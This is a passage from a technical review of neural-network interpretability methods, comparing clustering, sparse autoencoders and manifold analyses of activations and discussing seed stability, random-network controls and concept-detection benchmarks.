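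A fairer test would replace each weak activation with the average of that unit's weak activations. This would keep the unit at a normal level and remove only the differences between weakly activating inputs. If accuracy hardly changed, the peak and a constant would be enough to describe the unit. If accuracy dropped, the weak activations must carry information that the network uses. One could repeat this for each activation range, noting whether accuracy rises or falls.

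The evidence so far that moderate activations have content is fairly strong, since the specific labels La Rosa and colleagues found in the middle ranges didn't appear in untrained networks. We have weaker evidence that this content accounts for most of a unit's useful function.

The same test would be worth running on sparse autoencoder features. Claude 3 Opus's high ratings for four features from a smaller Claude 3 model were for strong activations. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders also discard weak values, which is harmless if those values are interference but otherwise loses real information before anyone names the features.

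### Changing the top examples

A description based on a few images is also easy to manipulate. Oikarinen and Weng cite two 2023 studies, by Nanfack and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues, that showed this for explanations based on the highest activations. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found that feature visualizations are easy to fool.

MILAN uses a trained network to describe a unit from its top 15 images. Suppose someone altered ResNet-50 so that 15 pictures of violins became the top images for a snow unit, but left the unit's response to all other images unchanged. The description would change from snow to violins. Even if ResNet-50 then misclassified all 15 pictures, its accuracy on the 50,000 validation images would fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

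Oikarinen and Weng hope that explanations of the whole range of activations will be harder to manipulate. They don't test this, but it seems likely for this kind of attack, because 15 images would barely affect a sum fitted to tens of thousands of images.

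## Whether activations form groups, sums or continuous surfaces

Clustering algorithms and sparse autoencoders return concepts for almost any data, even data without the structure they assume. K-means divides evenly spread points into as many clusters as the user requests, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs separate clusters of points as sums of directions. Finding clusters or directions is therefore weak evidence that the layer's activations have that structure.

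If profiles form separate groups with empty space between them, clustering describes them well. If each profile is a sum of several independent properties, a dictionary is the better choice. Both methods can fail when a property varies smoothly, because its profiles may lie along a manifold, a continuous curve or surface with no natural divisions. A dictionary can represent a straight line by varying the strength of one feature, but one feature can't represent a curve because the curve changes direction.

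### A radio receiver without groups

In the first version of their 2025 paper, Tuononen and colleagues re-tested the method of neural activation patterns on two networks. One was ResNet-50, with a sample of 12,832 ImageNet photographs. The other was DeepRx, which takes in a radio signal and estimates the bits that the sender transmitted. The researchers simulated the signals, so they knew the physical properties of each one, including its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which measures how far the signal stands out from the noise. They couldn't find the Python package that Bäuerle and colleagues had mentioned, so they wrote their own version of the original method and compared it with a modified one. The modified method prepares the activations as follows:

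1. Subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation, which turns every activation a into a z-score, z = (a − μ)/σ.
2. For each input and channel, estimate a smooth density of the z-scores over the Q positions by centring a small bell curve K on each value and averaging the curves. This is kernel density estimation: f(z) = (1/QH) Σ K((z − z_q)/H), where the width H is Q^(−1/5).
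3. Read off the height of the density at ten points between −2.576 and 2.576, a range that holds 99% of a normal distribution. Join the readings from all channels, so that 64 channels give a row of 640 numbers.
4. Measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between every two rows g and h:

D(g, h) = √( ½ Σₖ [ gₖ ln(2gₖ/(gₖ + hₖ)) + hₖ ln(2hₖ/(gₖ + hₖ)) ] )

The distance depends on how much two densities overlap. It is 0 when they are identical and 0.83 when they don't overlap. If two channels each have half their values in the same middle range, but the other half is in a low range for one and a high range for the other, the distance is 0.59. The density keeps differences in spread that an average discards, but z-scores also move the zero point, which Bäuerle and colleagues had wanted to preserve.

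With the original clustering settings, the original method left 73% to 95% of the ImageNet inputs and 59% to 97% of the radio signals unclustered. Bäuerle and colleagues hadn't reported how many inputs their method left out. The modified method did not solve this problem.

High dimensions and the small number of photographs per class could explain some of this. But the unclustered share of radio signals grew as the researchers added more signals, and one would expect it to shrink if groups existed but were under-sampled.

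Switching from leaf to excess-of-mass cluster selection and lowering the minimum cluster size from five inputs to three left far fewer inputs unclustered. But nearly all the receiver's signals then fell into one large cluster. Two measures of cluster quality, persistence and an index comparing density within and between clusters, stayed close to zero. Neither setting separated the signals into distinct groups.

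A two-dimensional UMAP map of the same profiles looked much more orderly. With the original method, the signals formed a single path from low to high SNR, while with the modified method they formed two paths that met at low SNR. The simulated radio environment made a visible difference only when the signal was strong, perhaps because heavy noise hides its effect. Tuononen and colleagues point out that conventional receivers also adapt gradually to noise, without switching between distinct modes, so a continuum makes physical sense.

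HDBSCAN also found no gaps, which supports the continuum seen in the UMAP picture. The picture alone would be weak evidence, particularly because the researchers had found UMAP too unstable to use before clustering. The continuum may simply come from the simulation, which drew SNR values evenly between −10 and 25 decibels. If it had used only −10 and 25, the layer would probably have had two distinct groups. An untrained receiver might also separate noisy signals from clean ones, but the study doesn't include one.

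The researchers found no clear sign in DeepRx's activations of how fast the user was moving or how widely the signal's echoes were spread in time. They trained small networks to predict both properties from the activations, but the predictions for unfamiliar signals were poor, and those for echo spread stayed near the average. At the bandwidth they used, a receiver can't separate echoes less than 174 nanoseconds apart, and the simulated spreads ran from 10 to 300 nanoseconds. DeepRx copes with echoes anyway. The activations may not encode these properties, so we can hardly fault clustering for missing them.

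### Foreign signals as a test of the clusters

Tuononen and colleagues judged whether the clusters were useful by checking how many unfamiliar signals fell inside them. They simulated signals with an echo spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, far beyond anything in DeepRx's training data, and compared these with ordinary test signals.

| | Original method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals placed in a cluster | 91.8% | 79.0% |
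| Foreign signals placed in a cluster | 15.6% | 2 signals |

The modified method almost never accepts a foreign signal, but it also rejects about a fifth of ordinary ones. That could be a good tradeoff for a warning system, but the researchers acknowledge that the result comes from a single scenario. Other kinds of unfamiliar signal might be much harder to detect.

They also treat the result as indirect support for the quality of the clustering. It is weak support for the existence of layer-wide concepts, because a method can recognise foreign signals without finding any groups. The test measures how well a method finds the outer edge of the data, whatever the shape inside it, so one cluster that covered all the ordinary signals and nothing else would score perfectly.

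### Two hundred regions or nineteen directions

The best argument for sums is that they can describe the same activations with fewer components than groups can. Suppose a layer represents colour words by adding one direction for the colour, one for the language of the sentence and one for the word's grammatical role, and that it distinguishes 10 colours, 5 languages and 4 roles. Clustering then needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 regions, while a dictionary needs 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 directions. A sixth language would add 40 regions but only one direction.

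The regions are also awkward to use as concepts, because French colour words are spread over 40 of them and no single region represents "French". A density-based method with a minimum of five inputs per cluster would need at least 1,000 colour words in just the right proportions, and would miss any combination that rarely occurs.

Rumbelow uses colour, language and grammatical role to explain a limit of her method, Exemplar Partitioning. Two activations are close together when they share their most heavily weighted features, so coarse regions separate activations by the heaviest feature and finer regions split them by lighter ones. For example, if the three properties have weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 on directions at right angles, two activations that differ only in colour are 4.2 apart, compared with 1.4 for language alone and 0.7 for role alone.

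| Distance threshold | Regions | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Colour |
| 1 | 50 | Colour and language |
| 0.5 | 200 | Colour, language and role |

No threshold gives five regions, one for each language. If language had the largest weight, some threshold would, and no region would isolate colour. Labels are also biased towards the feature with more weight. Someone who looks at the members of a fine region will probably name it after the colour they share, even if the region exists because of their grammatical role. Rumbelow suggests comparing neighbouring regions instead, since the difference between them may reveal the feature with less weight.

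Her prompts with pairs of colours, such as "40 (blue) red", show the same thing in a real model. The coarse dictionary had only a region for each final colour. A finer one had six regions, one for each ordered pair of different colours, such as "red after blue" or "red after yellow", but no region for "blue in brackets".

She then removed the prompts that ended in yellow. The coarse dictionary had a red region and a blue region, and the finer one split each in two by whether the colour in brackets was yellow. Yellow affected the boundaries but never had its own region. In the original experiment, the dictionary reached 29 regions at even finer settings, and these matched the colour pairs much less well than six or seven regions did.

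The experiment is too small to show that a dictionary can need fewer directions than there are colour pairs. Three colours in two positions need six directions, and they also form six ordered pairs of different colours. Ten colours would need 20 directions but form 90 pairs.

A partition with no "French" region can still hold information about a text's language, because a classifier can add up regions to recognise a property that no single region isolates. Rumbelow trained linear classifiers to recognise properties such as a text's topic or language from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions, they reached 82% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, and with 20,295 regions, 90.5%. Because the classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, guessing alone would account for a good part of those figures.

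Exemplar Partitioning did slightly better than a sparse autoencoder on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Given a random text with the concept and a random text without it, the best region scored the first higher 93.7% of the time on average, compared with 91.1% for the best autoencoder feature. This is weak evidence for groups, because the score was a token's cosine similarity to the region's mean, which uses the region as a direction and ignores its boundaries. A classifier that only counted words scored 93.1%, so a method can do well on this benchmark without revealing much about the network's activations.

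### Branches and loops

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, used a technique from topology that allows for shapes other than compact groups. The technique, called mapper, builds a graph from overlapping clusters:

1. Run 300,000 images through GoogLeNet and record one layer's profile at a random position in each image.
2. Compute the length of every profile, and divide the range of lengths into 70 intervals that overlap by 20%, 30% or 50%.
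3. Cluster the profiles within each interval, using DBSCAN.
4. Draw a dot for each cluster, and link two dots if their clusters have profiles in common.

Mapper can recover a circle from points scattered around it. Suppose we measure each point's distance from the lowest point and cover the range of distances with three intervals. The middle interval contains two separate arcs, so the graph has four dots joined in a loop. K-means would return pieces of the circle without recording how they connect.

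In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, one chain of clusters split into two branches, one leading to the legs of dogs and horses and the other to human faces. The cluster at the fork contained 381 profiles, mostly from pictures of rugby balls, Indian elephants and wigs. Pictures of rugby players and elephants include both legs and faces, which helps explain why these seemingly unrelated classes appear together at the fork. The mapping algorithms UMAP and t-SNE scattered the same profiles all over their maps.

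In a later layer, six clusters formed a loop through the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs, foxes and similar animals. Rathore and colleagues also found forks in the last layer of a smaller image network, where a cluster of horses and deer split into one branch for horses and another for deer. In BERT, a cluster for the word "in" and other prepositions split into uses about time and place.

The long chains may reflect only how strongly the layer responds to the images, with no gradual change of meaning along them. Mapper only links clusters from overlapping intervals of length, so profiles that point the same way but differ in length will appear as a chain. Forks and loops are more informative, because a difference in length alone can't produce them.

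To check the fork between legs and faces, Rathore and colleagues applied principal component analysis to its profiles and about 86,000 neighbours. The two branches were separate from the neighbours, which they take as confirmation that the fork is real. But DBSCAN had selected these profiles because they formed dense clusters, so separation is expected. Running the same check on randomly chosen pairs of clusters would show how strong this evidence is. Rathore and colleagues say that the stability of their graphs needs more study, that nobody has a reliable automatic way to choose the settings, and that users could adjust the settings until the graph matches what they already believe.

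### Days of the week on a circle

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can represent a curved manifold as many separate features. Suppose a property varies around a circle of radius 1. Four directions spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point on the circle, but a point halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each. The L1 penalty for that point is then 1.41, compared with 1 if the dictionary had a direction pointing straight at it. Training therefore favours adding more directions around the circle, and someone reading the features one by one may not notice that they belong together.

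Engels, Michaud and colleagues turned this reasoning into a search method in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped the directions of a trained autoencoder by cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation using only the directions in one group, and looked at the shape of the resulting points. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week arranged in order round a circle, along with circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. They also edited activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use these circles for sums such as adding two days to Monday.

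To decide whether a two-dimensional shape is more than two ordinary features, Engels and colleagues ask whether some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or parts that never occur together, as with breeds of dog. Their separability index measures how much one axis reveals about the other, at the rotation where it reveals least. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line:

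M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

Here f is a point, v and c set the line's angle and position, and ε is 0.1. If two features are equally common and never occur together, a band along one feature's axis contains half the points. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, the best band contains only about 22%, so the index separates the two cases well. But if the points form seven tight, evenly spaced clumps around the circle, the best band contains two clumps, or 29% of the points. That is close to the value for a continuous ring, so a circle found this way could still consist of seven separate groups.

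### Spokes on the circle

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between the days of the week are meaningful in a language model's activations. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over 20 sentences for each day, such as one about missing a train on Monday, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved an activation in layer 2 around the curve in equal steps and recorded the effects on later layers and the predicted next word.

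Moving the activation the same distance changed the model's behaviour much more between weekdays than near one, so the behaviour went round the circle in seven jumps. Behaviour changed more smoothly when the activation was moved in layer 28, close to the output, which may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth behaviour when they edited a late layer.

The researchers also measured how strongly a tiny change to layer 2 affects layer 28 at points on and around the curve. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven weekdays, and these insensitive zones extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie in insensitive zones with sharp boundaries between them. Excluding weekday names from the model's predictions weakened the pattern but did not remove it. Mistral-7B had the same pattern, while in GPT-2 XL it was clearest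 for movements along the ring.

Time of day is the obvious candidate for what positions between the days on the ring might represent, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported evidence for this in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock times with the seven days and found that later times moved the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, when neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving an activation along the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but moving it the same distance along the off-ring part of the difference between early and late times changed the prediction by an hour or two.

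In nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations for weekdays formed seven clusters with little between them. Sentences that could have meant either of two days did not fill the gaps either. Changing the context moved all seven clusters together but did not rotate them around the ring.

The weekday activations thus combine several shapes. They form groups by day, arranged in calendar order around a ring, and clock time lies on an axis at 88 degrees to the ring's plane. The sum of a day component and a time component would describe such a profile quite well, although each component needs a different kind of description.

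These results also fit with the finding that models use the circle for arithmetic, because adding two days to Monday only requires seven positions in the right order, and nothing has to lie between them. But a circle may not guarantee that a model uses it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but did not compute with it.

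Weekdays are a hard test of continuity because English has seven names for them and none in between. Radio noise varies continuously in strength, and many of the properties for which researchers have proposed manifolds, such as location, colour and degree of belief, also vary continuously. The result is a reason to test those manifolds one at a time, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that they will break up in the same way.

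### Local regions with their own directions

Shafran and colleagues combine clusters and directions in a model called a mixture of factor analysers. An activation in region k is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the region's centre, Wₖ holds its local directions and z gives the position along them. Such a model can cover a curve with short, straight pieces. Seven cluster centres on a circle of radius 1 leave the worst-placed points 0.45 from the nearest centre. Giving each centre one local direction, along the circle, reduces the largest error to 0.10. The pieces don't need to match anything in the network, so a good fit would not show whether the points form a ring or seven spokes.

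These models were trained on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each region. The researchers set the starting centres with K-means, then adjusted the centres and directions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Activations near a boundary can belong partly to several regions.

One region in Llama covered film and television genres. Moving an activation to the region's centre made words like "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the region's local directions shifted the output towards fantasy, television series or spy stories. Another region covered the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, historic registers and government committees. A region's ten directions are partly arbitrary. Rotating them within the space they span gives an equally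 good model, so only that space has a definite meaning.

Gemma's regions mostly followed particular words, while Llama's mostly followed topics, even with 32,000 regions. To measure how often a broad concept spans several regions, the researchers had a language model check whether each of 670 regions shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours. It judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would make these figures easier to judge.

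Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of a typical decomposition was interpretable, weighted by the size of its parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures probably overstate the difference. Their method has only two parts to interpret, a centre and an offset, and annotators accepted an offset if an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant ones lacked. They accepted an autoencoder feature only if its existing automatic description matched the text, so a coherent feature with a bad description would fail.

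Editing experiments give a better comparison. On one benchmark, a method must find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, such as a place's continent, so that changing that part changes the model's answer as intended. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B, including a version of the new method that could use only the centres of its regions. DAS uses labelled examples to learn where each variable lies.

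| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions with directions | Centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

The centres alone were enough for facts about places, which suggests that the model stores these facts roughly as groups. Removing the local directions halved the score for the position of an answer, so this variable depends on differences within regions. Describing a single network can therefore require both groups and local directions.

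The regions beat the autoencoders on all eight combinations of model and task. But the researchers trained the regions on the benchmark's training examples and took the autoencoder scores from an earlier study, which may account for some of the lead. On the multiple-choice task in Llama, ordinary principal component analysis scored 74.3, ahead of the regions at 70.5.

When the goal was to make the models write about a chosen concept, moving activations towards a region's centre achieved roughly twice the median score of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third more in Llama, apart from one layer. Using more regions didn't reliably improve the score. Telling the model what to write about worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, so the practical gain is smaller than the comparison with autoencoders implies.

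### Measurements that would separate the three shapes

A large collection of ordinary inputs often can't show whether activations form groups, sums or continuous surfaces, because the researcher doesn't control which values of a property occur in it. Activations for photographs of kittens and adult cats may form two groups only because the collection has few pictures of cats at ages in between. Researchers can learn more by changing one property at a time and comparing the resulting activations with what they would expect from each structure.

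| Test | Separate groups | Sum of directions | Curved manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a property in small steps | The profile jumps from one group to another | The profile moves along a straight line | The profile moves along a curve |
| Make the same change with other properties held at different values | The shift may differ each time | The shift stays the same | The shift turns gradually along the curve |
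| Move an activation from one value to another and run the rest of the network | The output barely changes, then switches | The old property fades as the new one grows | The output passes through intermediate values if the move follows the curve |
| Cluster with smaller and smaller regions | The number of regions levels off for a while | The number multiplies as each property separates | The number keeps growing steadily |

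For the colour words, the second test would subtract the activation for English "red" from that for French "rouge", and the activation for "blue" from that for "bleu". If language is a direction, the two differences should be nearly the same, and adding either one to the activation for "green" should give something close to the activation for "vert". If a dictionary correctly predicts activations for combinations absent from its training data, that is much better evidence for sums than a low reconstruction error on familiar combinations.

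The last test requires plotting the number of regions against the distance threshold itself. Plotting it against the percentiles that Exemplar Partitioning uses would hide a plateau, because lowering the percentile always shrinks the threshold until fewer pairs count as close, even if this splits a tight group.

These tests also need an untrained network for comparison, because gradually adding noise to a radio signal gradually changes the activations of almost any receiver. Editing the activations is a stricter test, because it checks whether the rest of the network responds to the in-between values. In DeepRx, a researcher could move the activation profile of a 5-decibel signal halfway along the path towards that of a 15-decibel signal. If the receiver uses SNR as a continuous variable, its confidence in each bit should then resemble its confidence for a real signal at about 10 decibels.

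## Whether the recovered concepts belong to the network

If a researcher finds a group of tokens that all come from legal citations, the network may have learned to treat citations as a kind of text. But the group could also reflect the researcher's choice of documents, the algorithm's random starting values, or the labeller's tendency to find themes. Researchers try to rule out these other explanations by repeating the analysis, running it on an untrained network, checking what the concepts predict, and editing the network's activations.

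### Training the same autoencoder twice

An SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features belong to the network, another seed should lead to the same features, though perhaps in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M by training two SAEs from different seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

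They then paired the features of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights, which determine when a feature activates, and once with the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

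Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts activated it. The feature paired with it in another run responded to characters embedded in longer words. A feature can therefore have a good description without being reproducible, and a single run misses many features that a researcher would have found meaningful.

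Agreement between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with a penalty on large codes than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, which seems like the minimum for claims about individual features.

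Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs:

| Training activations | Features with the same partner in both pairings | Features that also pass the 0.7 threshold |
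|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

At 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, although hardly any features matched strictly. A match under the looser criterion doesn't mean much on its own. In one example from a ReLU SAE, both pairings matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

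Even the 29% may overstate the agreement, because both runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Two full-sized runs with different seeds would show how much agreement is possible.

### Different features for the same space

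Two SAEs can also learn different features that cover the same space. Suppose part of an activation varies over a plane. One SAE covers the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane from at most two directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features would count as shared.

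In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, with 16,384 features each, and checked how often each feature's direction reappeared. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in 75% of runs. These features look more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the criterion ignored the encoder.

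The unstable features from different runs covered much the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that lying in a shared plane can make features unstable, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

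Unstable features also seem to matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions were more often about fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. This is fairly reassuring for a researcher with only one dictionary. But more training doesn't eliminate unstable features, because their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

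Reproducibility alone is also not enough to show that a concept is real. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, and a network's units never change between analyses, but this does not make those directions or units concepts. In the GPT-2 study, 81% of a ReLU SAE's features were stable, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variation in the activations (83% compared with 89%). Gerasimov and colleagues could avoid this tradeoff between stability and explained variation by building new dictionaries from the most reproducible features of several runs, but that requires training several SAEs first.

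### Clustering the same stream in another order

Exemplar Partitioning has no random starting weights, but its regions depend on the order in which activations arrive. Rumbelow processed text through Gemma-2-2B in five different orders, at each of three levels of detail, and paired the regions of different builds by the cosine similarity of their means. To predict which regions would reappear, she calculated a score for each one from a single build:

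D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is the region's coherence. A loose region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.3 scores 1.95, while a tight one with 200 members and a coherence of 0.8 scores 2.11. The smaller region should be more stable because its members are closer together, which determines its mean more precisely.

The score D ranked regions by stability fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.68. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average matched cosine of 0.80 to 0.83, depending on the level of detail, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth. By Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7, a typical region in the top fifth would count as shared, but one in the bottom fifth would not.

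These results don't show that regions are more stable than SAE features, because the dictionaries had only about 300 to 4,900 regions, and smaller SAEs are more stable too. The means of two different regions can also be quite similar, since both are averages of real activations. Judging a matched cosine of 0.6 therefore requires knowing how similar a region is to its neighbours in the same dictionary. The method's advantage is that D identifies the doubtful regions without building a second dictionary.

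The stability of the k-means tree of Qwen2.5 activations across seeds still needs to be tested. Fel and colleagues found that in image networks, k-means concepts changed less between subsets of the images than concepts from the other methods they compared, which gives some reason to hope that the tree is stable too.

A more demanding form of repetition is to use a different method. Rumbelow compared her regions with the features of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google. She listed up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region mean and each feature, then measured how much the lists overlapped. Two lists of 100 tokens that share 50 have an overlap of 0.5. In a dictionary of 203 regions, about one region in five had an SAE feature with an overlap above 0.5. Even with 20,295 regions, only 7% of the SAE's features had a region that matched this well.

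Two methods can find the same concept and still show low overlap here, as Rumbelow points out. If a concept occurs on 5,000 tokens and two directions rank those tokens in unrelated orders, their top 100 lists will share about two tokens. A match is therefore more informative than a failure to match. When two methods with such different assumptions give similar lists, the similarity is hard to explain by either method's assumptions, although both may still be picking up a pattern in the text.

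### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds concepts in a network with random weights, the network can't have learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In some versions all the weights were random, while another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a token had a different vector each time it appeared.

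A language model described 100 features from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), then used the descriptions to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks were similar, especially in the larger models, while the noise control scored close to chance. In an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers".

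An untrained transformer knows nothing about words, but it still gives each token its own vector and carries that vector through its layers. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, so it gets a good score. To measure how specific the features were, Heap and colleagues used the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token v. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 1.39. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it stayed lower. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average description score isn't evidence that they have.

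Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of check on GPT-2. With random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the descriptions could still score well. The collapse is a little surprising, since features for single words should be easy to find again. Still, retraining with several seeds can expose a failure that does not show up in description scores.

Few clustering studies have compared trained networks with untrained ones as a control. Among the methods for images, NAVE did, and its segments matched objects much more often in a trained vision transformer than in an untrained one. Rumbelow compared language models before and after instruction tuning, but both versions had already learned to predict text. The k-means tree has not yet been tested on randomly initialised models, which its author lists among the remaining tests.

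An untrained language model would probably give tidy clusters too, because k-means would group repeated uses of the same word. A cluster for "in" is therefore weak evidence of learning. Separate clusters for "in" in medical and other contexts are only slightly stronger evidence, because even random attention weights mix a token's vector with those of the words before it. The split between physical and abstract nouns is more convincing. With random embeddings, "table" is no closer to "chair" than to "justice", so a network needs training to group words for furniture.

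### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the dictionary instead of the network. In one baseline, the decoder directions are random and stay fixed while the rest of the SAE trains. In another, the encoder weights are random and fixed. A softer version lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. The paper summarises the results on real language models as follows:

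| | Fully trained SAEs | Baselines with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a partly random dictionary does almost as well on these tests, a good score can't show that the learned directions belong to the network. But the softer baseline isn't very random, and it leaves the SAE plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to it. The versions with fully frozen parts are a cleaner test, although the other half of the SAE still trains in both.

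The paper also includes an experiment with known features. The researchers combined 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered three features, even though it explained about two-thirds of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones.

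TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable in the GPT-2 experiments, so two methods can have similar agreement between seeds but very different accuracy. The artificial data may be unusually difficult, because the features were independent of one another and packed very tightly. But the experiment still shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right features.

### Detecting a concept in new texts

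A correctly identified concept should help to predict something. The concept-detection benchmark AxBench has 500 concepts, such as "biographical information about a person". Each has 144 training texts and 72 test texts, and half the texts in each set contain the concept. For every concept, Rumbelow chose the region that best separated the training texts with the concept from those without it, then used that region on the test texts. A text's score was the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's mean.

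The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counted as half. Suppose three texts with the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The text with the concept scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

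These are the average scores at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Rumbelow takes all the figures except her own from AxBench's published results.

| Method | Use of the labelled texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Trains an intervention for each concept | 0.965 |
| Linear probe, or difference of averages | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, best setting | Chooses a region | 0.937 |
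| Bag of words | Fits a classifier to word counts | 0.931 |
| Language model given the concept's description | None | 0.921 |
| SAE, chosen feature | Chooses a feature | 0.911 |
| SAE, original feature | None | 0.755 |

The bag of words, which doesn't use the network, scores higher than even the best-matched SAE protocol, so a high score here is weak evidence of how Gemma represents a concept. A better test would use texts that express a concept without its usual words, or that use those words in another sense.

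The lead over the SAE is also less secure than it looks, because 0.937 is the best of ten results on the test texts. Rumbelow tested five dictionaries, each with both means and exemplars. The five results with means average 0.918. With exemplars, only the finest dictionary beat the SAE, at 0.914. Choosing the setting on a separate set of concepts would remove the advantage of picking the best test result.

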